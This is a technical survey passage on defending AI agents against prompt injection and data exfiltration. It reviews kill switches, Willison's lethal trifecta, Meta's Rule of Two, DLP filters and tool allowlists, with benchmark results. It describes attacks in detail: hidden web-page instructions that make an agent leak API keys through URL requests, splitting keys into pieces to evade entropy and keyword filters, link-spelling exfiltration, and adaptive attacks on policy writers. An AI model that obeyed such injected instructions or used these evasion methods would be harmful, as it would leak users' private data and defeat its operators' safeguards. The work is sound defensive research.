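If a hijacked assistant leaks two records a minute and staff notice after 20 minutes, a kill switch that takes one minute to work limits the loss to 42 records. If stopping the assistant requires a new software release that takes 40 minutes, the loss is 120 records. The switch cannot stop an attack that takes only one email, and it does little if nobody notices the attack for a week. David C recommends logging tool calls and responding to failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed. A series of calls refused by the allowlist can therefore alert staff that they may need the switch.

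The division is not strict, since a $50 limit on refunds is an allowlist rule that also caps the size of the loss. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a stack of model-based defences likewise made leaks less severe without preventing them. Operators can also limit losses outside the application. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, suggests that any passwords or keys a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little from them.

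### Rules for what an agent may combine

If the model and the layers may fail together, a designer can try to remove one of the conditions the attack needs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The shop's assistant has all three. Willison advises avoiding the combination. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

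An *Economist* article from September 2025 recommended that AI engineers work like Victorian bridge builders, who built in redundancy because they could not trust their iron. Willison agreed with much of this but thought it wrong for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. Redundancy works well when flaws occur at random, as in the 0.06% calculation, but much less well when someone is searching for them.

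Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest ingredient to remove, but removing it completely can be hard. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses supplied by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the model to spell out a user's name by following the links. The tool's rule allowed every address, and none contained the full name for a filter to recognise. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it has fetched.

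Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta modelled its rule on one from the developers of the Chromium browser. According to Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), the Chromium rule dates from 2019 and forbids code from combining all three of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison calls Meta's rule the best practical advice available. He thinks its main improvement on his own rule is the words "change state", which cover actions such as `issue_refund` that can do harm without revealing anything.

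The shop could drop any one of the properties. Without A, the assistant would read only messages from trusted senders, which makes no sense for customer service. Without B, it could answer general questions but not look up orders. Without C, it would write drafts for an employee to send. An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet with no access to internal systems, then gains that access but permanently loses the ability to communicate.

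If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving its actions. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the testers in Anthropic's study refused few dangerous commands. Meta also warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and describes the rule as a supplement to other security measures. The rule doesn't cover cost either. An assistant that only reads untrusted help pages has property A alone, but it can still run up a large bill.

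Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so such rules will probably be needed for a long time. An agent's designer should therefore ask what the worst result would be if an attacker could use its tools directly. David C says that if the operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use of a language model.

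The argument rules out a guarantee, at least for models built as they are now, but it doesn't limit how low attacks' success rate can go. It is therefore compatible with Anthropic's result of no successes in 720 attempts. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar joked afterwards that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and Rehberger's attack on auto mode followed later that month.

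### Do the rules forbid useful products?

But people want agents precisely because they combine these abilities. An assistant that reads incoming mail, knows its owner's affairs and acts on both breaks every rule above. David C cites one solution whose own author, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Meta concedes that some popular uses, such as background work where asking for approval would defeat the purpose, will be hard to fit into its rule. Wang and colleagues add that many defences look better in tests than they would in practice. Most test tasks are fully specified in the user's request, so a defence can ignore whatever the agent reads along the way and still score well, whereas a real agent often has to act on what it reads.

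OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting, strictly limits outgoing network requests to make data theft harder. Users lose live browsing, which is replaced with stored pages, as well as agent mode and the deep research feature. OpenAI says that the setting is not intended for everyone, that injected text can still distort answers, and that some risk of data theft remains. Willison approves of the design because it uses fixed rules that no text can override, but he also takes its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's normal settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

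The rules restrict combinations within a session, and many products can work with a narrower one. The shop's host could fetch only orders that match the sender's email address, and send replies only to the address stored with the order. If someone forged a customer's address, the reply would go to the real customer. Refunds could go only to the original payment card, up to $50. The assistant would still handle the broken kettle without an employee, and a hijacked model could do little more than a dishonest customer can. Systems that track where each piece of data came from apply similar restrictions more generally (see the section on tool allowlists).

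This works because the shop knows in advance the few actions a support email should lead to. A personal agent with access to its owner's mail, files and bank account has no such short list, so the objection is much stronger there.

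## Experiments on filtering outgoing data

Once the support assistant has read order 20417, its context window contains a stranger's name and address, and a DLP filter may be the last check before they are sent out. Filtering is difficult for a shop because legitimate replies also contain private data. An email saying "Your kettle will go to 14 Mill Lane" is a leak unless it goes to the customer who lives there.

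### Where a filter looks

The host can inspect text at four points:

- In the prompt, a filter can remove personal data before it reaches the company that runs the model.
- In the arguments of a tool call, it can check what the model wants to send. The body of a `send_email` call is here.
- In the network request, it can check the final web address and contents, whichever tool produced them.
- In the reply, it can check the text that the user will read.

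Some products filter only part of an application's outgoing data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a filter that checks prompts and replies, but according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, it doesn't check tool-call arguments or the tool results that the application returns to the model. A company that relied on it alone would leave the body of every `send_email` call unchecked. If the operator has turned on logging of model calls, the logs also keep the original, unmasked request.

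Other designs spread checks across an agent's run. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer with ten checkpoints, including one that looks for known credential formats just before a message goes out. Only two of the 110 cases in its preliminary benchmark involve exfiltration, so it provides little evidence of how well that check works.

### How it recognises private data

Most filters start by looking for patterns. An Argentine identity number, for example, has two digits, a full stop, three digits, a full stop and three digits. Many other numbers have the same format, so the rule in Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* also requires a keyword such as "DNI" or "Identidad" within 250 characters. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but makes filters miss more sensitive data.

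Payment card numbers contain a Luhn checksum, which the filter verifies. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is divisible by ten. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. The check removes about 90% of accidental matches, but a parcel-tracking number can still pass by chance.

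Passwords and API keys, the secret strings programs use to log in to a service, often have no fixed format. Filters look instead for strings with high entropy, a measure of how varied the characters are, because random keys tend to score higher than words.

In exact matching, the operator gives the filter a table of real records, and the filter flags only values from that table. Microsoft hashes the reference data, so the table contains scrambled fingerprints instead of the values themselves. Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* lists fewer false alarms as the main benefit. The shop also benefits because its host can look up whose address is in an outgoing email and compare that person with the recipient, which no general pattern can do.

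Trained classifiers use the surrounding words to find names and addresses in free text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that labels every token as harmless or as belonging to one of eight categories, such as private phone numbers or secrets.

An operator can also plant canaries, which are invented records that no legitimate task needs. If an order for a nonexistent customer appears in an outgoing email, the alarm is almost certainly correct. Planting fifty such orders could reveal someone copying the whole database, but it would not detect the theft of a single real order, such as order 20417.

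When a filter finds a match, it can block the message, mask the private part or only record the event. AWS's filter offers all three, and replaces masked text with a label such as `{NAME}`. An operator can also hold the message for an employee to review. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a less disruptive method for prompts, which replaces real values with invented ones and restores the originals in the displayed reply. None of its 1,124 test queries sent a known private value to the model's provider. But if a host also restored the real values in tool calls, a hijacked assistant could still email them to an attacker.

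### Data that leaves without a trace in the reply

In February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how much a check on the final reply would miss (*Silent Egress*). They built an agent that previews web pages automatically and asked it to summarise a page in each run. The attacker's page contained an instruction for the model to verify its connection by requesting a web address with the user's API key in it. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and its prompt contained the key in plain text.

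The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The page loaded either directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the key either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), including 238 of the 240 runs with a whole key and 185 of the 240 with a split key. No requests reached the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

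In 95% of the successful attacks, the final reply looked harmless. The agent summarised the page as asked but sent the key out in a separate web request. A filter that checked only replies would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

The 88% counts requests that reached the attacker, whether or not they contained a key. The paper's results for each combination imply that the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 295 runs, or 61%. For split keys, this share, which the paper calls Leak@1, was only 26%. The paper reports a lower figure, 16%, for Leak@3, which covers the first three requests. That is impossible under the paper's own definition, which counts a run if any of the first *k* requests contains sensitive data, so Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1.

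The paper's example of splitting also has a mistake. It divides the 20-character key SECRET_API_KEY_12345 into four pieces of four characters, which leaves out the last four digits. The paper defines a rate for runs in which all the pieces arrive but does not report it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be led to send fragments, but not how often an attacker would get a usable key.

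Lan and colleagues say they set up their experiments to favour the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret directly in the context. They also suggest that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The recent tests of larger models suggest the opposite, with 2.87% of indirect attacks working on GPT-6 Sol. But the result about harmless-looking replies probably applies more widely, since any agent that can make web requests can leak data without mentioning it in its reply.

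### What the test of defences shows

Lan and colleagues then tested several defences, with 30 runs each. The instruction was always in the page body, and the model had to send the key whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
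| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most convincing. The model tried to reach the attacker's domain in all 30 runs, and the host blocked it every time because the domain was not on its list. According to the paper, an attacker could still get data out by taking over a permitted site or using one that forwards requests elsewhere.

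The test of the rules against suspicious addresses was easier than the result suggests, because one rule blocks any web address with "collect" in its path and the attack sent the key to `/collect`. An attacker could avoid that rule by renaming the path. The paper calls this defence redirect detection, but the attack in this test used no redirects.

The absence of leaks with the two content filters is harder to attribute to blocking. The keyword filter blocks addresses containing words such as "secret" or "password", but the model tried to send data in only 7 of the 30 runs. With the entropy filter it never tried, and chance cannot explain a fall from 30 attempts to none. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but a filter of this kind runs in the host after the model has written its request, and the paper describes no message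 telling the model about it. They explain the keyword result by saying that the model sometimes encoded the key, but an encoded key should have passed the filter and reached the attacker, and none did. Something else probably differed between the runs.

None of these tests used split keys either. The paper says that splitting gets past simple DLP filters, which follows from how the filters work, but it doesn't test this.

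### Working through the entropy rule

Entropy can be calculated by hand for a short string. If character *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The sample key SECRET_API_KEY_12345 has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore each occur three times, and the other 14 characters occur once. Its entropy is therefore

14 × (1/20) × log₂(20) + 2 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3) ≈ 3.03 + 0.82 = 3.85

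The filter in *Silent Egress* flags values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0, so it would let the paper's sample key through. If the defence test used that key, the filter could not have blocked it when it was sent in one piece.

The rule also misses short strings and hexadecimal keys. The entropy of a string of *n* characters is at most log₂(*n*), which it reaches when every character is different. For 16 characters the maximum is exactly 4.0, so no string of 16 characters or fewer can trigger the rule. A hexadecimal key uses only 16 symbols (0 to 9 and a to f), so its entropy can't exceed 4.0 at any length and the rule never catches one.

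A lower threshold would close some of these gaps. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a secret scanner with a default threshold of 3.5, which would catch the sample key. But the sentence "please send the parcel to my new address" has an entropy of 3.65, so a filter using entropy alone would flag it too. The scanner combines the entropy score with other evidence, such as the name of the field that contains the value.

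### How accurate the detectors are

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that it finds. A filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall but would be useless.

Gorijala compared nine scanners on 198 values that one organisation's web pages had exposed. TruffleHog, a well-known scanner, raised eight false alarms but found only about a third of the values. SecretFinder found slightly fewer and raised 1,402 false alarms. Gorijala's own SecretSifter did best, with 86.8% precision and 79.8% recall, but he already knew what kinds of key the organisation used when he developed it. The 198 values also include 40 identifiers that are not secret on their own.

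Many studies of personal-data filtering use Presidio as a baseline, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft that combines pattern matching with a model for recognising names. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's classifier on 32 sets of text, including customer-support messages, and ran Presidio on some of them for comparison. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio on tutoring conversations, and *PIIBench* (2026) tested it on a collection assembled from several sources.

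| Detector | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | Exposed values in web pages (Gorijala) | 89.9% | 35.9% |
| SecretFinder | The same values (Gorijala) | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| Privacy Filter | Secrets in source code (de Bourcy and colleagues) | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| Privacy Filter | English customer support (Uppala) | 46.2% | 84.1% |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring (*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*) | 25.4% | 74.7% |
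| Presidio | Mixed sources (*PIIBench*) | 15.2% | 12.7% |

The same tool can get very different results in different tests. Presidio found every US social security number in *Mind the Gap* (2026) but none of the 23 credit card numbers in *PIIBench*. *PIIBench* counts an item as found only if the detector gets its category and exact boundaries right, which probably explains part of the difference. Published figures are a poor substitute for testing a tool on the operator's own messages.

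Overall scores also hide how well a filter handles the categories that matter most to a particular operator. Uppala gives each category an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In English customer-support messages, Privacy Filter scored 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. The record of order 20417 consists mostly of a name, an address and a list of purchases.

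Large language models find a lot of sensitive data that pattern matching misses. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in *Mind the Gap*, a language model missed 22.3% of people's names in unfamiliar text, while a smaller conventional tool missed 4.9%. The paper concludes that the language model is unsuitable as the only detector, even though it had the best overall score.

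These tests mostly use text that nobody wrote to evade a detector. An attacker can easily write text that evades one, because many detectors depend on clues in the surrounding words. De Bourcy and colleagues measured this dependence in Privacy Filter, which found 71% of secrets when a preceding phrase identified them, but 36% when they stood alone. For phone numbers, the share fell from 92% to 32%. A hidden instruction to send only the number would therefore help an attacker considerably. Unusual spacing also makes detection harder. When the testers put odd gaps inside personal data and secrets, Privacy Filter found 63% of them.

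### What false alarms cost

A detector that is accurate in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because real leaks are rare. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a trained model reached an F1 score of 0.985 on a sample in which half of the strings were secrets. If its errors were evenly split, it misclassified about 1.5% of the secrets and 1.5% of the other strings. At those error rates, if only one string in 1,000 were a secret, the model would raise about 15 false alarms for each secret it found.

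Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, set each detector's threshold so that, for any one category of PII, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At these thresholds, their own small classifier found 98% of credit card numbers and 92% of social security numbers on one benchmark, while a larger model from NVIDIA found 69% and 49%.

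Those figures depend on what counts as a real item. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the benchmark to exclude many numbers without supporting context, such as the supposed passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Under the original labels, their recall for social security numbers was 24%. Excluding ambiguous numbers makes sense for reducing false alarms, but a careful attacker would also send numbers without context.

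At a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each of its 12 categories, the classifier would wrongly flag 1.2% of messages in the worst case. For a shop that answers 2,000 emails a day, that is 24 emails. If there were one real leak a day, at least 24 of every 25 alarms would be false. Blocking the flagged emails would leave 24 customers without a proper answer, and an employee who reviewed every alarm might soon approve the emails without reading them, as the testers in Anthropic's study often did.

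The shop would also get many alarms for messages that contain personal data but don't leak it. A classifier would correctly detect the address in "Your kettle will go to 14 Mill Lane", for example, but the customer needs that sentence. The shop would therefore do better to match outgoing text against its own order records and use a classifier only for data those records don't cover.

Masking can also make text less useful. On the maths tutoring text, three out of four of Presidio's alarms were wrong, often because it flagged ordinary mathematical notation as personal data, and a lesson is of little use without its numbers. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that in fields such as medicine and law, excessive redaction can remove details that a reviewer needs. Uppala advises engineers to expect 40 to 55% of Privacy Filter's alarms outside finance to be false. On synthetic medical and legal text,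 precision was even lower, at about 32%.

### Catching data in pieces

If an attacker gets the model to send SECR, ET_A, PI_K and EY_1 in four separate requests, no piece contains a forbidden keyword, and none is long enough for the entropy rule to apply. A filter has to check more than one request at a time to detect the leak.

With session-wide matching, the host keeps the text already sent and checks it together with each new request. The four pieces join to form SECRET_API_KEY_1, so the keyword filter would catch them by the fourth request at the latest. An attacker can defeat simple joining by sending the pieces out of order, but the host can instead compare each piece with the secrets it is protecting. For a random key made of letters and digits, the chance that an unrelated four-character piece matches at a given position is about one in 15 million, so two or three matches are strong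 evidence of a leak. This comparison works less well for names and addresses, whose fragments occur in ordinary text, and not at all for single characters.

Many existing tools don't keep such a history. *CAMP* (2026), which proposes cumulative masking over a whole conversation, classifies Presidio and three other approaches as working one turn at a time. Li's design keeps a risk score for each session, which rises with suspicious events and fades over time. As the score grows, the host adds a warning to the prompt, then blocks risky tools, then stops the agent from starting other agents. A patient attacker could wait for the score to fade or send each request in a new email, so the shop would also need to match across sessions.

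Rate limits reduce how much data can leave before somebody notices. If the host allows two requests to unfamiliar destinations per session, an attacker sending four characters at a time gets only eight. But the entropy rule in *Silent Egress* ignores values of 10 characters or fewer, so an attacker could send a random 20-character key in two halves without triggering the rule or exceeding the limit. The limit and the filter need to be set together, so that sending a secret in pieces small enough to escape the filter would take more requests than the limit allows.

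The third remedy is to track where data came from. Lan and colleagues propose doing this with an adapted form of taint analysis, a technique from conventional software security. The host marks text from a web page as tainted, and anything the text influences inherits the mark. When tainted data reaches a sensitive point, such as the arguments of a web request, the host can block the call or ask for approval. Splitting a key into four-character pieces doesn't help the attacker, because each piece has the same origin as the whole key.

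They didn't test this, and it is hard to determine which inputs influenced which outputs. A language model processes its whole context together, so a cautious host would have to treat everything the model writes after reading a customer's email as tainted, and the shop's assistant could never reply. A more workable rule is to label the private data. Anything from `read_order` would carry the identity of the order's owner, and the host would send it only to that person.

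### Cost attacks

A DLP filter does almost nothing to stop cost attacks, because an endless help page contains no private data. Small classifiers take little compute. Hsu and Berlin measured a median of 20 milliseconds per input for their model and 174 for Privacy Filter on the same hardware. But a filter can add to the bill if it is a large language model that also scans tool results, because the shop then pays for every padded page twice. Blocking an email can also add to the bill if the assistant rewords it and tries again, since each attempt is another paid model call.

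## Experiments on tool allowlists

A tool allowlist is easier to enforce than a DLP filter, because the host only has to compare a call's name and arguments with rules written before the attack. The hard part is writing rules that are narrow enough to stop an attacker but still let the assistant do its work.

### From a proposed call to an executed one

When the model proposes a call, the host takes it through five steps:

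1. It looks up the tool. The shop's list has four names, so the host refuses `export_customers` even if the shop has such a function elsewhere.
2. It validates the arguments. A refund has to be a positive amount, and an order number has to have five digits. The host refuses any argument it doesn't recognise.
3. It checks who owns the records named in the call. For `read_order`, it compares the customer on the order with the sender of the email. It takes the sender from the mail system, because a hijacked model could supply any name.
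4. It asks a person for approval if a rule requires it.
5. It carries out the call with narrow credentials, such as a payment key that can return money to a card but cannot pay a new account. If an earlier check has a bug, the payment company still refuses.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes this arrangement as separating the actions a model proposes from those a host authorises. The design also records each decision so that the operator can find the call that caused a failure. If the host cannot complete a check, for example because the order database is down, it should refuse the call.

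When the host refuses a tool call, it usually returns an error to the model so that the model can try something else. This helps a legitimate task continue, but it also gives a hijacked model another attempt.

### Policies for refunds and emails

For the shop's two riskiest tools, the rules could look like this. The numbers are examples.

| Tool | What the host checks | Rule | If the call breaks the rule |
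|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | Order | Belongs to the customer who wrote in | Refuse |
| | Amount | No more than the price paid, minus earlier refunds | Refuse |
| | Amount above $50 | An employee has approved this order and this amount | Hold for an employee |
| | Total | No more than $100 per customer per month | Hold for an employee |
| | Destination | The host always uses the original payment card | The model cannot choose one |
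| `send_email` | Recipient | The host uses the address stored with the order, or the sender's if the assistant has read no order | The model cannot choose one |
| | Body | Passes the DLP filter; links only to the shop's site | Refuse |
| | Number | At most two per incoming email | Refuse |

Tool arguments are safest when the model doesn't supply them. If `send_email` has no recipient field, a hidden instruction can't redirect the email to another address. The monthly cap on total refunds prevents an attacker from getting a large refund by splitting it into several small ones.

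### Four strengths of list

Allowlists differ in how much of a call they cover:

- A list of tool names permits or refuses a whole tool, so the hostile email gets past it.
- A list with argument rules also restricts what the model can do with each tool, as in the table above.
- A list of network destinations restricts where any program in the application can connect. It matters most for agents that run code, since code can open connections without a separate tool call. This was the type of list that blocked all 30 attempts in *Silent Egress*.
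- Rules on where the data in a call came from can permit an action with some data and refuse the same action with other data. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of the last kind called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. It attaches two labels to every message and tool result. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. If the model has read *n* items with reader lists *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, only people on all the lists may read what it writes next:

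*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

Suppose the hostile email's reader list contains its sender and the shop staff, and order 20417's contains its buyer and the shop staff. Once the assistant has read both, only the staff are on both lists, so the host blocks the assistant's next message to the sender. As with taint analysis, encoding the record or splitting it up does not help the attacker. In the kettle case, the customer is on both lists, so the host sends the reply.

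The integrity label is harder for a shop to use, because refusing every action that follows untrusted text would stop the assistant from replying. FIDES can instead keep the untrusted text away from the main model. The host stores the email in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. If the main model needs something from the email, a second model with no tools reads the text and must answer in a fixed format. For the shop, the format could be an order number and one of four types of complaint. A hidden instruction could not pass a sentence to the main model, but it might make the second model return the wrong type of complaint, or the wrong order number, which the ownership check would catch.

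CaMeL, another system from 2025, derives the steps of a task from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. Hostile text can then change a value that the agent handles but cannot add a step. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It blocked every injection of the kind it was designed to stop, but its developers showed that it could leak data indirectly, for example through errors that an attacker triggers.

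Developers have to rebuild an agent to use either system. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead puts the check immediately before each tool call. The host freezes the arguments, so that it runs exactly the call it checked, and matches each argument against earlier data to find its origin. It then applies two tests. The origin test looks for a path from untrusted text or a secret to an unsafe action. The permission test compares the call's effects with what the user's own request authorised, including any limits on resources, budget and time. The paper proves guarantees for a strict version of PACE, but all its experiments use a looser one, in which a call that fails the origin test can still run if it passes the permission test.

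### What the experiments found

Most of these studies use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel service and bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task with an attack. One of the defences in the original paper was a simple list of tool names. Before the agent read any outside data, the model chose the tools it would need for the task, and the host removed the others. With this defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with about half the time without a defence (the paper gives 47.7% in one place and 57.7% in another).

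This simple list worked well because many tasks only involved reading data, whereas the attacker needed to send or change something. In 17% of cases, however, the tools for the task were also sufficient for the attack. The list also failed when the agent could not know in advance which tools it would need.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) adds rules on the arguments of tool calls. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so a model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting to Slack, and later restricts the posts to the user's own account. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The host refuses the call to `send_email` because no rule permits it.

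A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy permits nothing extra, the host adopts it automatically; otherwise, the new policy needs approval. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the policies, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

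In these tests the researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates depended partly on the policy-writing model resisting the injected text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns of this weakness, in which hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules.

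An August 2026 paper, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), compared several defences on the same tasks and attacks. Its own system, SARA, checks each risky call against the user's request and against information from earlier authorised calls. AgentDyn, the second benchmark, has more tasks in which the agent discovers the next step along the way. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
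|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 72.5% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| List of tool names | 2.0% | 66.7% | 1.8% | 44.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 40.9% | 0.1% | 25.3% |
| SARA | 0.06% | 66.7% | 0.2% | 56.0% |

The task completion figures are from runs without attacks. The list of names reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly on AgentDojo but by about a third on AgentDyn, where the agent often could not choose its tools in advance. In the same paper, when SARA could no longer refuse a call because of its arguments, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 2.49%, while task completion rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

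Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three recent models. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AgentDojo, PACE cut the success rate of the most successful group of attacks from 100% to 8.1%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 74% to 72%. In a smaller test with an open model, Qwen-3.8-27B, tracing the origin of data was too strict by itself. It stopped every AgentDojo attack but reduced the share of tasks completed from 77% to 14%. The permission test also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 65% of tasks.

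The headline figures make PACE's effect on task completion look more certain than it is. The share of tasks Qwen completed fell from 63% to 61% in the full AgentDyn benchmark, but from 67% to 33% in the smaller sample.

Results for the same defence also vary widely between papers. CaMeL let through at most 0.28% of attacks in the August comparison, but up to 36% of the most successful group of AgentDojo attacks in the tests of PACE. The models and attacks differed, but CaMeL's protection should depend little on the model, so each team's setup probably matters too. Progent did much worse in the tests of PACE than in its own paper. On the PASB benchmark, attacks on Qwen succeeded 80% of the time with Progent and 85% without it. On MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions, a plain allowlist reduced attack success on GPT-5.6 Luna from 87% to 16%, while Progent reduced it only to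 46%. Researchers may not configure a rival's system as well as their own, but operators who install it may also configure it poorly.

### Attackers who know the policy

Most of these figures come from attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues had already shown how misleading such tests can be. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe tested whether Progent would also fail against an attacker who knew how it worked.

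The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to act as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They tested it on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, pairing each task with every attack goal in its environment. The adaptive attack described the harmful action as a harmless, already authorised step, so that the policy-writing model would add it to the allowlist. They ran everything three times.

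| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attacker adapted. The percentages correspond to 17 successes with the standard attack and 13 with the adaptive one, each out of 480 attempts. The difference is small, and the rate rose in one environment and fell in the other. The researchers suggest that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the adaptive attack may have been weaker. The three repetitions gave similar results, but they used the same tasks and a setting that reduces randomness, so they provide little evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks.

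The experiment shows only that Progent withstood one hand-written attack aimed at the part of it that should be easiest to fool. The researchers call the results preliminary. They did not use an automated search like the one that broke the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study, and they did not try attacks that use only permitted tools. The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

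Li and colleagues tested PACE with an automated search for attacks, using 30 attack goals and up to 50 runs for each. The search reached 21 of the goals without a defence and none with PACE. With only 30 goals, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%. All 30 goals required an action outside the user's authority, so the experiment also did not test what an attacker can do with permitted actions.

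### What a list lets through

The most basic gap in tool allowlists is harm done through permitted tools. If a hidden instruction makes a travel agent book a worse hotel, the call looks exactly like a legitimate booking. AgentDojo contains two attacks of this kind, which Shi and colleagues excluded as outside Progent's scope. Wang and colleagues tested such cases with AgentPI, a benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Progent stopped nearly all attacks that switched to another tool, but it did little against attacks that changed an account number the agent was supposed to copy, invented a fact that decided its next step or distorted a calculation. In each of these three cases, the agent called a permitted tool with plausible arguments.

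The shop's rules handle a changed account number better, because the host takes the refund card from its own records. They do not help if the email leads the assistant to tell a customer something false.

Attackers can also receive stolen data through an allowlisted domain if it lets strangers open accounts, submit forms or share documents. Operators can reduce this risk by listing specific addresses and accounts instead of whole domains, and by allowing downloads but not uploads where the task permits it.

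Tool calls that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) gives an example in which an agent follows written instructions to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's password, and whoever controls the domain can read the record. The AGATE system stores the text of files the agent has read and searches later calls for pieces of it, so it can link the two steps, which a rule about either step alone would not do.

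AGATE recognises copied text, so rewriting the text can defeat it. In one test, the agent acted on a forged approval and tried to permanently delete emails. The host refused the call because it contained copied text, but allowed the next one after the agent changed the arguments. In six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks, the check also led the host to refuse at least one call.

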